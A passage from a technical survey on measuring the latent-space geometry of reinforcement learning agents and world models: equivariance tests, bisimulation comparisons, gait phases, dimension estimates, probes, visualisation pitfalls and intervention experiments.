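Here gₜ turns the image and T₋ₜ turns the output back. If the network is equivariant, the result does not depend on t, so the derivative is 0. The local equivariance error is the squared length of this derivative divided by the number of outputs, averaged over many images. When the output is a vector with no spatial layout, the paper's code does not turn it back, so the measure tests invariance instead.

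The chain rule splits this error into a contribution from each layer. In convolutional networks, much of the error came from downsampling and activation functions, which blur or distort fine detail differently when an image shifts by a fraction of a pixel. So the whole network is only approximately equivariant to shifts, even though each convolution is exactly equivariant to whole-pixel shifts. Gruver and colleagues found that, across hundreds of image classifiers, larger and more accurate models tended to be more equivariant, whatever their architecture.

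The Lie derivative needs a change that can be made arbitrarily small, so it applies to rotating a robot arm but not to mirroring a corridor. It is also only a proxy for equivariance to large changes, because small errors can add up over a large rotation.

### What has been measured in control agents

The last two methods come from image recognition, and Halvagal and colleagues leave the linear-map test of their own agents to future work. The closest large measurement for a game-playing agent is in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), which tested the evaluations of Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program, rather than its latent states. If a chess position has no pawns and castling is not possible, rotating or mirroring it does not change who should win.

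The test generated 200,000 such positions, applied seven rotations and reflections to each, and recorded the largest difference in Leela's evaluation, which runs from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The difference exceeded 0.05 for 20.2 per cent of positions and 0.25 for 0.6 per cent. Searching eight times as many continuations per position reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the consistency check.

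Positions without pawns are rare in master games, so they may be unusually hard cases. In ordinary positions, exchanging the two players' roles changed the evaluation by more than 0.05 in only 0.4 per cent of cases. Still, Leela evidently doesn't need exact symmetry to play at a superhuman level. The evaluations come from a search that combines many network outputs, so the differences don't measure how symmetric the network's latent states are.

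Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, test a related kind of equivariance in world models. They compare the latent states they get by letting the real system move and then encoding the result with those they get by encoding first and then predicting with the world model. The two agree if the model is accurate. The score, latent rollout consistency, is the R² between them after a given number of steps.

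Researchers trained DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on simple pendulum, cart and arm tasks. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even when their predictions went wrong within a few steps. To find out how, the researchers removed the parts of TD-MPC2 that estimate rewards and values and choose actions, and planned with its latent predictions alone. Performance dropped sharply for the image-based pendulum and cart models, whose consistency was near zero. Models with high consistency did as well as before. In a version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 tasks, consistency after 30 steps had no significant correlation with reward (−0.11).

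This test resembles the homomorphism's condition on transitions, but Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also require the latent state to preserve the full physical state. An encoder that merged mirrored states would fail that requirement even if it satisfied both homomorphism conditions. A tester therefore has to decide whether to treat merging symmetric states as a success or as a loss of information.

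### Building the symmetry into the network

If the designer knows a symmetry in advance, they can build it into the network without losing anything in principle. *SO(2)-Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that when rewards and transitions are symmetric, the optimal action values are invariant, Q*(g·s, g·a) = Q*(s, a), and the optimal policy is equivariant, π*(g·s) = g·π*(s). An agent therefore only needs to consider equivariant policies. *Reinforcement Learning Using Known Invariances* (Cioba, Kayal and colleagues, 2026) shows that how much experience a table-based learner needs then depends on the number of state-action pairs left after merging symmetric ones, such as 8 instead of 16 in the two-by-two grid.

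Van der Pol and colleagues build the symmetry into each layer by averaging its weights over all the symmetries:

S(W) = average over g of K_g⁻¹ W L_g

L_g is the matrix that applies the change to the layer's input, and K_g applies the corresponding change to its output. Suppose a layer takes the robot's two coordinates and outputs scores for "up" and "right". The reflection swaps the two inputs and the two outputs. If the rows of W are (3, 1) and (5, 7), swapping both rows and columns gives (7, 5) and (1, 3), and the average has rows (5, 3) and (3, 5). The averaged layer always has two free numbers instead of four, and experience in one cell also improves the policy in the mirror-image cell. Networks built this way learned faster than unconstrained ones on CartPole, a grid world and Pong.

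A network built to be equivariant passes a symmetry test at any stage of training, even before it starts, so passing doesn't show that the network learned the symmetry. *Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models* (2026) uses the test to check for programming errors. It applies a random rotation and measures the distance between the actual and expected latent states, relative to the latent state's length. The error was at the limit of the computer's precision for images and about 0.0001 for learned 3D models.

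*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (Wang, 2026) shows that a perfect score guarantees little else. Wang trained world models on a limited range of orientations, such as a quarter turn, and tested them on the rest, measuring prediction error relative to a baseline that always predicts no change. The equivariant model's error was the same at every orientation, while an unconstrained model's error was typically 12.7 times higher in the worst unseen orientations in two dimensions and 17.2 times higher in three.

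In three dimensions, the equivariant model's error was 0.43 at every orientation, where 1 means no better than predicting no change. A short proof shows that this model's error cannot vary with orientation, whatever its weights, so Wang does not count the constant error as evidence of learning. The larger unconstrained model fitted the familiar orientations at least as well. Training it on rotated copies of the data removed most of its disadvantage, leaving errors 1.06 to 1.46 times higher in unseen orientations. A symmetry score is therefore evidence of learning only when the network could have failed the test.

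### When the assumed symmetry is wrong

Real tasks are seldom perfectly symmetric. Wang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, call a built-in symmetry incorrect if it links two situations that both occur but need different answers, and extrinsic if it links real situations to ones that never occur. For example, when a camera views a table at an angle, image rotation is an extrinsic symmetry because it produces an image the agent will never see, rather than the view of a rotated table.

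They tested extrinsic and incorrect symmetry on pairs of images of three toy ducks. The network had to tell which of eight rotations turned the first image into the second. With extrinsic symmetry, such as an angled view, the equivariant network still beat an ordinary one, especially when data was scarce. To make the symmetry incorrect, they reversed the direction of the correct answer whenever the yellow duck was to the left of the orange one. Rotating the scene can change which duck is on the left, and so reverse the correct answer, but the equivariant network must give the same answer before and after.

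Reversing the direction makes no difference for two of the eight rotations, 0 and 180 degrees. For the other six, the network can be right at most half the time. Its highest possible accuracy is therefore 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 62.5 per cent, and the trained network's accuracy matched this limit.

*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) extends this to symmetries that hold in only part of a task, and to numerical predictions such as values. Suppose two mirrored states occur equally often but have values of 1 and 0.8. A network that must give both states the same value minimizes its average squared error by predicting 0.9, which leaves an error of 0.01, the variance of the two values. The paper also shows that extrinsic symmetry can be harmful, so the benefit seen in the duck experiment is not guaranteed in general.

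In reinforcement learning, an error in one place can spread, because the value of each state depends on the values of the states that follow. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, compare the true task with a symmetric version made by averaging it over all the symmetries. If ε_R is the difference in reward for some state and action, and ε_P is the difference in transition probabilities, one update of the action value can be wrong by at most

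δ = ε_R + 2γ V_max ε_P

where V_max is the largest possible value. The optimal action values of the two tasks then differ by at most the largest δ divided by 1 − γ, anywhere in the task.

Suppose a grid world has four-way rotational symmetry except for one obstacle, which blocks a move that works in the three rotated positions. In the averaged task, the move succeeds with probability 0.75 in all four positions, so ε_P is 0.75 at the obstacle. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, V_max is 10, δ is 13.5 and the bound is 135. Two values can differ by at most 10, so the bound shows how a local error can spread but gives no useful limit on its size.

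As Chang and colleagues added obstacles to a grid world, strictly equivariant DQN lost performance much faster than the other agents. In Swimmer, a simulated robot whose symmetry is nearly exact, strictly and approximately equivariant agents achieved the highest final returns. With a UR5e robot arm, where collisions and joint limits break the symmetry more severely, both kinds of agent became unstable or collapsed.

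Chang and colleagues' method trains one symmetric and one unconstrained model of the task and switches off the symmetry wherever the two models' predictions disagree strongly. It worked well with obstacles and gave the best results on the UR5e arm, but it needed extra computation. Comparing the two models could also help a tester find where the task itself is asymmetric. An agent that represents mirrored situations differently in those places may be right to do so.

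## What geometry do ordinary agents form when nothing in training asks for it?

Many of the encoders described so far were trained with a loss that favoured smooth, straight or invariant latent states, so finding the property afterwards mainly confirms that the loss worked. Ordinary agents learn only to earn reward or to copy demonstrations, so any order in their latent states is a by-product. The fullest comparison of such latent states with a definite ideal comes from small grid worlds. The measurements for simulated robots are scattered and cover different things, some of which don't concern latent states.

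### An early comparison with an ideal

*Using Bisimulation Metrics to Analyze and Evaluate Latent State Representations* (Albers, Suau and Oliehoek, 2021) defines an ideal latent space and measures how close a DQN agent's latent space comes to it. In the ideal space, the distance between two latent states is proportional to the bisimulation distance between the situations they represent, using the original metric, which takes the maximum over actions.

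To score a network, they took every pair of states and calculated

r = correlation of ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ with d(sᵢ, sⱼ), over all pairs i, j

where d is the bisimulation distance. They defined the ideal as r = 1. Two further scores replaced d with the difference in immediate reward and the difference in optimal action value, each for the action where it is largest.

Rescaling the latent space doesn't change a correlation, which avoids the main problem with raw slopes. But neither does adding a constant to every distance. Suppose a task has two states at a bisimulation distance of 1, and an irrelevant lamp that can be on or off. An encoder could place the two images of each state 1 apart and images of different states 2 apart. Then r is exactly 1, although switching the lamp moves the latent state half as far as changing the task state does.

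The score also depends heavily on which distances are chosen as the ideal. In the corridor, the step encoder's distances correlate at 0.99 with differences in value, but at only 0.04 with the on-policy bisimulation distances. A low r can therefore mean that the encoder is orderly in a different way.

### Three phases of DQN training

The main experiment uses a three-by-three grid. The agent has a position and a heading, can move forward or rotate, and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the centre. Each observation also includes an irrelevant feature with one of five random values, so every real state has five versions, which the ideal encoder would map to one point. Rotated copies of a state are also bisimilar, even without relabelling actions, because the moves are relative to the agent's heading.

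In a network with 50 units per hidden layer, training went through three overlapping phases. At first the latent states grouped by reward. DQN calculates its training targets with an older copy of the network, which changed only every 50 episodes in this experiment. Before the first change, only immediate rewards distinguish states, and the states one move from the reward formed their own cluster. After that change, the states two moves from the reward separated as well.

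Next, the correlation with bisimulation distance rose but never reached 1. In the last phase, the network grouped states by value. The correlation with optimal action values climbed in steps to nearly 1 as the agent converged on the best policy, while the correlation with bisimulation distance declined again from about episode 200. Halvagal and colleagues later found similar value-like grouping in DQN but not in PPO.

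The decline makes sense because DQN's loss penalizes only errors in action values. States with equal action values can differ in what happens next, and the loss does nothing to keep their representations apart. Albers and colleagues saw a comparable learning process in a larger grid, the game FrozenLake and a partially observable hallway, and none of their networks matched the ideal exactly.

Network size had opposite effects during and after training. The networks that came closest to the ideal during training had hidden layers just large enough to learn the best policy. Larger networks could fit the values without first grouping equivalent observations. But by the end of training, the larger networks matched the ideal better, because small ones had to arrange their hidden layers by value to produce the right outputs. Among networks large enough to learn the best policy, hidden layer size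 correlated only weakly with the best match during training (−0.118) and the final match (0.272).

The encoding of the superfluous feature also mattered. Albers and colleagues wrote its five values as fractions from 0 to 1, as five on/off inputs, or as the whole numbers 0 to 4. The raw inputs had correlations of 0.251, 0.087 and 0.015 with bisimulation distance, respectively. Large networks came closest to the ideal with the fractions and were furthest from it with the whole numbers. Some of the structure a tester measures in a latent space may therefore already have been in the input.

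### Does it help to push the network towards the ideal?

Albers and colleagues also trained networks with an auxiliary loss that moves the distance between each pair of latent states towards the value given by the metric. In one network with 10 hidden units, the final correlation was 0.98 with this loss and 0.11 without it. They then tested generalisation in two ways.

One test drew the superfluous feature from ranges up to 1,000 times as wide as in training. The auxiliary loss generally helped for small and moderate ranges but hurt for very wide ones. It also worked less well in networks with 65 hidden units. After the researchers faded out the loss during training, these larger networks started to represent the feature again.

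Very wide ranges do harm because the ideal barely separates states that need different actions. Under the ideal, states with the same best action are on average 0.141 apart and states with different best actions 0.144, compared with 0.175 and 0.333 when latent distances follow the optimal action values. A network near the ideal that still reacts slightly to the superfluous feature is therefore more likely to choose a wrong action, because a small shift in the latent state can move it to one that needs a different action.

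In the other test, the effects of the actions were changed, the hidden layers were frozen and only the output layer was retrained. The auxiliary loss reduced the errors in the new action values for all but very small networks. Grouping states by value seems to suit the agent's current task, and grouping them by bisimulation seems to suit related tasks. The evidence comes from tiny environments, where the exact metric can be computed for every pair of states.

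### Phases of movement in locomotion policies

A simulated running robot has a continuous range of postures, so nobody can list all pairs of its states. Some researchers look for repeating phases of movement instead. Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, studied HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, TD3, had trained the policy to run well. Their method has four steps:

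1. Record five episodes of 1,000 time steps each.
2. Use UMAP to reduce each observed state, which consists of 17 heights, angles and velocities, to a point on a two-dimensional map.
3. Group the points into clusters, trying every number of clusters from 2 to 20.
4. Keep the number for which the current cluster best predicts the next one.

This gave ten clusters. From nine of them, the robot moved to one particular cluster more than 70 per cent of the time. In the usual cycle, which ran through six clusters, the robot was in the air, landed on its front leg, pulled in its rear leg, leaned back and took off again. From the sixth cluster, it restarted the cycle almost as often as it went through four more clusters first.

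Yasui and colleagues supported this reading in three ways. The table of transitions shows the cycle and its branch, but this check is partly circular because they had chosen the number of clusters to make transitions predictable. Images of the robot show similar postures within each cluster. This evidence is more independent, but it relies on a person's judgement. They also fitted a simple additive model to the policy's actions in each phase. It explained 61 to 90 per cent of the variance and gave more weight to the body's rotation speed when the robot was about to take the longer route.

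They conclude that the policy had internally acquired a phase structure, but they clustered the robot's observed states, not the network's activations. Any controller that makes a robot run produces a repeating gait, even a fixed program with no latent state. The phases describe how the policy moves this body and don't show whether the network represents them.

The method failed to give consistent phases for other bodies. Yasui, Matuki and Sato (2026), in *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies*, therefore clustered the state and action at each step together with the next state and action. They also chose the number of clusters with a new score, which discourages the robot from staying in one cluster:

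order score = Σ wᵢ (1 − Pᵢᵢ) · max Pᵢⱼ, with the maximum over j ≠ i

Here wᵢ is the share of time in cluster i, and Pᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from cluster i to cluster j at the next step. A separate rotation score measures how consistently the transitions circle the centre of the map in one direction. Both scores run from 0 to 1. The table gives averages over ten random seeds for the old and new methods.

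| Robot | Order score | Rotation score |
|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 0.174 → 0.462 | 0.371 → 0.670 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.775 → 0.846 | 0.614 → 0.756 |
| Walker2D (two legs) | 0.007 → 0.023 | 0.403 → 0.476 |

The new method uses the order score to choose the clusters, so its gain in that score is unsurprising. The rotation score is fairer evidence, and most of its improvement came from adding the actions and the next step to the data.

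Walker2D's order scores could be tiny even if its gait were regular, because the score falls the longer a robot stays in each phase. A robot that goes through its phases in a fixed order and spends ten steps in each has a 0.1 chance of leaving a phase at any step, so its order score is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Walker2D did stay in its clusters longer than the other robots. HalfCheetah scored highly partly because each of its phases lasted only about one time step, which makes them closer to single frames of a stride than to phases in the usual sense.

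### Loops in the memory of walking robots

Recurrent policies, which carry a memory from one step to the next, give more direct evidence. Rush, Jayaram and Humbert (2023), in *From Data-Fitting to Discovery*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk and recorded the 128 numbers in its memory. As the robot walked, these numbers traced a smooth, nearly elliptical loop. World models can straighten their latent paths without a loss term for straightness, but a memory that follows a steady gait repeats with each cycle, so its path forms a loop.

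The researchers compared this loop with the path of the 12 joint torques, using a measure from neuroscience called tangling:

Q(t) = max over t′ of ‖ẋₜ − ẋₜ′‖² / (‖xₜ − xₜ′‖² + ε)

The vector x is the latent state or the torques, ẋ is its rate of change, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. Tangling is high when the path passes through nearly the same point in two different directions. Apart from ε, tangling is the square of a slope, so low tangling means the latent state's velocity is a smooth function of its position.

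The torques traced a figure of eight and had high tangling, while the memory had low tangling. This difference held whether the robot walked forwards, backwards, sideways or in turns. At higher speeds the loop kept its shape but moved to a different part of the latent space. After a push, the memory returned to its usual loop within one or two strides, though this test followed only one robot. Separately trained networks formed nearly identical structures.

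Some of this smoothness may have simpler explanations. A path has more room to avoid crossing itself in 128 dimensions than in 12. The reward also penalised joint acceleration and changes in torque, so training explicitly encouraged smooth movement, though not smooth latent states.

Interventions can show whether the memory matters for walking. *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots* (Rush, Heckman and colleagues, 2023) found that fragile controllers kept walking when the experimenters set the memory to zero, which suggests that these controllers relied more on their sensors. They also had more unstable resting points in their latent dynamics and balanced worse when told to stand still. *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots* (Rush, Heckman and colleagues, 2024) combined sideways pushes with removing selected neurons, and identified recurrent neurons that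 contribute to robust behaviour.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, also found loops in agents trained on mazes and video games. They gave agents the same task over many episodes without clearing their memory. Trained networks settled into closed loops and returned to them after small disturbances, whereas in random networks the disturbances grew. Similar routes through a maze had loops with nearby centres.

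To check whether similar actions alone explained this match, Li and colleagues made a random network produce the same action sequences. Its match between routes and loops was strong in only about three dimensions, compared with at least ten in the trained networks. When they put an agent into a new run with only the best-matching dimensions of its memory intact, it typically settled on the best route in about 50 steps rather than 250. Scrambling just those dimensions removed the advantage. However, the repeated episodes encourage loops, and Li and colleagues leave tasks without such repetition, including continuous control, for later work.

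### How many dimensions can a policy reach?

A robot's state may consist of a hundred numbers that seldom vary independently. Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris (2025), in *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces*, prove that the states a trained policy can reach lie near a low-dimensional manifold, which is a surface that looks flat at close range but may curve overall. If the agent has dₐ action dimensions, the manifold's dimension m satisfies

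m ≤ 2dₐ + 1

The actions push the state directly in dₐ directions. The effect of these pushes changes as the state moves, which can add another dₐ directions. One more direction comes from the drift that happens whatever the agent does. The bound does not depend on the number of state dimensions.

The theorem applies only to short stretches of time from one fixed starting state, in a smooth environment without randomness, where actions affect the state's velocity linearly. The policy must be a simplified network with one extremely wide hidden layer, trained in very small steps with exact information about action values. Tiwari and colleagues also estimated the dimension of the states visited by agents with one-hidden-layer policies in four simulated robot tasks. All four estimates were below the bound.

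Their estimator uses only the ratio of each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour to its distance to its nearest. If the points are spread evenly in d dimensions, the share of points whose ratio exceeds μ is μ⁻ᵈ. For example, the ratio exceeds 2 for half of the points on a line but for fewer than 1 per cent in seven dimensions.

*Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (Dong, Adhikari and colleagues, 2025) applied the same estimator to recordings of expert controllers. The table lists its estimates beside the theorem's limit.

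| Robot | Numbers in the state | Action dimensions | Limit 2dₐ + 1 | Estimated dimension of states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | 2 | 5 | 3.98 |
| Reacher | 11 | 2 | 5 | 3.65 |
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | 7 | 4.35 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | 13 | 6.58 |
| Ant | 111 | 8 | 17 | 7.83 |

Every estimate is below the limit, which fits the theorem, although the recordings cover much more than short stretches from one starting state. The limit is low compared with the 111 dimensions of Ant's state, but it excludes only 4 of HalfCheetah's 17.

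The theorem and these estimates concern states of the environment, such as joint angles and speeds, rather than latent states. But they also imply a limit on the dimension of the latent states in agents without memory, because a network with a finite Lipschitz constant can bend, stretch or flatten a surface but cannot raise its dimension. If the observations lie on a seven-dimensional surface, the latent states form a set of at most seven dimensions, even in a network with random weights. So low dimension alone is not evidence that training has organised the latent space.

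### Measuring the activations themselves

Dong and colleagues also measured the last hidden layer of policies that had learned to imitate the experts. Ordinary training settings strongly affected the layer's geometry. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, squeezed the latent states into a few dimensions, though no one had set out to do this. In extreme cases for Swimmer and Hopper, the states lay along a single curve.

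This compression was harmful when the latent states had fewer dimensions than the expert's actions. HalfCheetah's six torques varied in about 5.3 dimensions, and a smooth function of fewer variables cannot reproduce them all. With plenty of clean data, more latent dimensions generally meant lower error. With little or noisy data, results were best when the latent states and actions had about the same number of dimensions. A cheetah controlled from images also performed best near that point. Dong and colleagues describe the link as a correlation, because weight decay and the other settings they varied also change other aspects of training.

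Lee (2026), in *Diffeomorphic Hidden-State Steering*, measured the latent states of an imitation policy for a robot arm, a transformer whose latent state has 512 numbers. Lee replayed the training demonstrations for a task called Square and collected about 27,000 latent states. Principal component analysis, which finds the straight directions of greatest variance, showed that 29 directions held 90 per cent of the variance.

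Lee tested whether the same directions matter throughout the latent space by dividing the latent states into eight clusters and finding the 29 main directions in each. The angles between the clusters' sets of directions averaged 44.7 degrees. Identical sets would average 0 degrees and random sets of this size about 78, so the clusters' sets overlap considerably but differ in orientation.

Lee takes this as support for a curved surface, but the average angle alone cannot establish curvature. The average gives the 29th direction as much weight as the first, and the weaker directions are hard to determine from one cluster's data. Dividing the same latent states into eight random groups would show how much of the angle comes from sampling.

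Lee also tested whether the policy needs the remaining variance. Removing everything outside 29 main directions lowered the success rate in Square from 79.0 to 66.7 per cent, and from 39.7 to 21.7 per cent when the observations were noisy. Lee first gave every latent number equal spread, so these 29 directions may hold a different share of the variance. In another task, which needed 23 directions, success fell from 72.0 to 17.7 per cent. In Square, keeping 29 coordinates of a learned curved map gave a success rate of 80.0 per cent without noise and 48.7 per cent with it. The small part of the variance that a straight projection discards can evidently matter a lot.

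*MyoChallenge 2025* (2026) raises a similar concern about actions rather than latent states. In a policy that controls a simulated human body, 50 components explained 95 per cent of the variance in the control signals, but the task may need more dimensions than such counts suggest.

### Low dimension is not smoothness

Dimension is the number of directions in which latent states vary, while smoothness limits how fast one quantity changes with another. A latent space can be low-dimensional without being smooth, and vice versa. Suppose an encoder maps cells 1 to 5 of the corridor to the numbers 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4. Its latent space is a line, like the step encoder's, but neighbouring cells are up to four units apart, and the Lipschitz constant of the values is 0.344 instead of the step encoder's 0.1.

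A smooth path can also span many straight directions. Suppose a robot walks around a circle, and the encoder outputs the sine and cosine of its angle, of twice its angle, and so on up to 14 times its angle. The latent state moves smoothly along a one-dimensional closed curve, but principal component analysis finds 28 directions with equal variance. Lee's figure of 29 is also a count of straight directions, so the latent states could lie near a surface of much lower dimension.

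Smoothness is easier to test in low dimensions. Halving the gaps between sampled states takes about 2ᵈ times as many samples in d dimensions, which is 128 times as many in seven dimensions and infeasible in 512. Even in low dimensions, a tester should compare states that the agent visits, because on a curved surface the point halfway between two latent states may not correspond to any situation, and the network's behaviour there may not matter.

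Several basic measurements seem to be missing for ordinary controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues measured how well such agents ignore distractors, but no one appears to have made a comparison like that of Albers and colleagues for robots such as HalfCheetah. The published estimates of activation dimension come from imitation policies, and Dong and colleagues list reinforcement learning as future work. A useful first study would replay HalfCheetah's recorded states through its policy network, which has just two hidden layers of 256 units. It could cluster the activations instead of the states, estimate their dimension and slopes, and repeat the analysis with the network's random starting weights.

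## When does passing these tests tell us how the agent works?

The HalfCheetah study suggested above would describe the shape of a policy's latent space. It would not show whether a person could read the robot's posture from that space, or whether the robot's movements depend on the space's shape. Papers often treat these three claims as one, but each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
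|---|---|
| The latent space has a certain geometry | Distances or directions measured in the full latent space and compared with a chosen standard |
| A person can read the task state from it | A probe that predicts the task state correctly in new episodes |
| The agent's behaviour depends on the geometry | A change to the latent states that alters behaviour in the way the tester predicted |

Suppose a corridor encoder outputs three numbers, the step count and the robot's column and row, and the layers that choose actions use only the step count. A person can easily read the column from this latent state, but overwriting the column doesn't change how the robot moves.

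### What a probe can extract

A probe predicts a known quantity, such as the robot's position, from frozen latent states. A linear probe computes weighted sums, ŝ = Wz + b. A nonlinear probe, usually a neural network with one or two hidden layers, can find more complicated relationships.

Suppose we probe the step encoder for the robot's column, which goes 2, 1, 0, 0, 1 from cell 1 to cell 5. The best linear probe explains 32 per cent of the variance, while the nonlinear formula |z − 3.5| − 0.5 gives every column exactly. But the formula uses an absolute value to account for the bend in the corridor, and the agent may never do that calculation, because it can choose every move from the step count alone.

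The more powerful a probe is, the less we learn from its success about how the encoder organises information. A large enough network can find the robot's position from the camera image, so it can also find it from the output of any encoder that hasn't discarded that information. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) explains that restricting probes to simple functions avoids such trivial results. But even a linear probe can read numbers that the agent doesn't use, like the column in the three-number encoder. And if a linear probe fails, the agent may still use the information, because the agent's later layers are nonlinear.

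Comparing linear and nonlinear probes helps show how a model stores information. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two world models trained on Breakout and Pong for object positions and scores. Nonlinear probes did only slightly better than linear ones, so the models seem to store these quantities in a nearly linear form. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also report the error of a nonlinear control network, trained independently of any world model, as a reference point for the probe errors. They split the data by episode, which avoids testing the probe on frames almost identical to its training frames.

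Echchahed and Castro describe probing for the reward and for the action an expert would take, neither of which requires the true state. In the work they review, probe accuracy on these targets correlated strongly with later control performance. Comparing encoders with such probes takes little compute, but the results don't show which information a particular agent uses.

### Probes and pictures of Σ-LeWM

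Zu, Przystupa and colleagues (2026) added two training losses to LeWorldModel in *Σ-LeWM*. One links the current latent state to the next latent state and the action, and the other links the action to the latent states before and after it. They also trained the model to predict several steps ahead. For the cube task, they fitted linear probes to 1,800 frames from 300 new episodes, again keeping each episode's frames together.

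In the table, the gripper-closed score is the chance that the probe ranks a random closed frame above a random open one. The other probe scores are R², the share of variance the probe explains.

| Model | Planning success | Gripper closed | Gripper position | Block's horizontal position | Gripper relative to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 66.5% | 0.988 | 0.837 | 0.929 | 0.775 |
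| LeWorldModel with multi-step prediction | 71.0% | 0.986 | 0.980 | 0.647 | 0.728 |
| Sub-JEPA | 70.3% | 0.980 | 0.929 | 0.898 | 0.887 |
| Σ-LeWM | 82.6% | 0.988 | 0.997 | 0.846 | 0.900 |

Σ-LeWM planned best, although the block's position was easier to read from LeWorldModel. Sub-JEPA almost matched Σ-LeWM on the gripper's position relative to the block but planned much less well. Only the scores for the gripper's own position rank the four models in the same order as planning success, and two of the success rates are too close for that order to mean much. So readability alone doesn't explain the planning results. The probe comparison also didn't include an untrained network, so we can't tell how much of each score comes from training.

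Zu and colleagues also plotted the latent states in two dimensions, using principal component analysis for the cube task. The closed-gripper states formed one compact region in Σ-LeWM's plot but were split up in LeWorldModel's. Yet a linear probe distinguished open from closed equally well in both models. The plots show that the gripper's state relates differently to the main directions of variance in the two models, but they are little help in judging whether it can be decoded from the latent states.

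For a gear-assembly task, Zu and colleagues used a supervised linear view, which uses the labels to choose a direction that separates success from failure. Σ-LeWM's successes formed a separate region, while LeWorldModel's were mixed with its failures. Supervised views can easily mislead because in 192 dimensions, the size of LeWorldModel's latent space, a linear boundary can separate almost any 193 points, however they are labelled. The contrast between the models suggests a real difference, but confirming it would take held-out episodes and a comparison with shuffled labels. Σ-LeWM assembled the gears in 74.9 per cent of trials and LeWorldModel in 10.9 per cent, and Zu and colleagues describe readable success states as only a candidate explanation for this gap.

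### How t-SNE and UMAP can mislead

Many latent-space pictures use t-SNE or UMAP instead, which bend the space to fit it into two dimensions. t-SNE starts by turning distances into neighbour weights:

p(j given i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between points i and j, σᵢ sets the size of the neighbourhood, and the sum covers all points except i. Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom by the same factor, which cancels, so the picture stays the same even though the data may have changed a great deal.

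Suppose latent states in the same group are 1 apart, and states in different groups are 3 apart. If we add 99 to every squared distance, these distances become 10 and 10.39. The groups have almost disappeared, but t-SNE still draws them as clearly as before. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses this property to prove that data with arbitrarily weak clusters can produce any clustered picture that t-SNE can draw. The construction preserves the order of the distances, so the picture can still show correctly which points are neighbours, but it doesn't show how wide the gaps are.

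A t-SNE plot can also hide structure that is present in the data. Bergam and colleagues show an example in which one badly placed point turns two clear clusters into a shapeless blob. They also prove that t-SNE cannot draw one point extremely far from all the others, and find that it often places distant outliers inside ordinary clusters. A plot of an agent's latent states could therefore hide a rare situation that the encoder represents very differently from the rest.

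Pictures can also break up a continuous path. *EmbedOR* (2025) reports that t-SNE and especially UMAP fragmented a developmental trajectory in data from human brain cells. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) shows that two UMAP runs with the same settings can differ, and that some visible patterns are artefacts of the drawing step. These problems could affect the gait phases described earlier, because Yasui and colleagues found their clusters on a UMAP map. Running the method with several random seeds would show whether the same phases return.

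Checking whether a plot of the latent space preserves neighbours helps, but it isn't enough to show that the plot is reliable. Trustworthiness measures whether neighbours in the plot are also neighbours in the data, and continuity measures whether neighbours in the data are also neighbours in the plot. In *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (2026), t-SNE generally scored higher than UMAP on both measures, but its scores could still fall sharply when the data changed. A tester should use plots to find possible patterns, then measure those patterns in the full latent space.

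### Changing the latent state and watching what happens

To find out whether a latent state affects behaviour, the tester has to change it:

1. Choose a direction, such as the average difference between the latent states of two situations.
2. Write down how the agent should behave if it uses this direction.
3. Shift the latent state, leave the observation alone, and let the agent act.
4. Compare the result with the prediction, and with shifts of the same length in random directions.

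Suppose the robot is in cell 3 of the corridor, where it should move down, and we change the step encoder's output from 3 to 4. If the agent acts on the step count, it will move right, back into cell 2. The next image shows the robot in cell 2, so the encoder outputs 2 and the robot turns round. In *Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control*, Jagtap (2026) points out that an agent's actions change what it senses next, so a tester has to plan for this feedback. The tester should state in the prediction whether the latent state will be changed once or at every step.

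In two well-known studies, changing a network's internal representation changed its output. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello from a list of earlier moves. Changing the network's internal representation of the board, while leaving the list the same, made its predictions fit the altered board. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Probes found plans in the agent's latent states, and changing those plans affected its actions, which is much stronger evidence that the agent uses the plans than the probe results alone.

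A negative result is harder to interpret. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) replaced activations in one layer of a language model with those from a run in which the agent or its goal was in a different place. The model's chosen action changed in none of 456 runs, although probes could read the task state. The study suggests that this information is spread over several layers, so changing one has little effect. The action also stayed the same in all 144 control runs, as it should have, but this is uninformative because the intervention didn't change the action in the main runs either.

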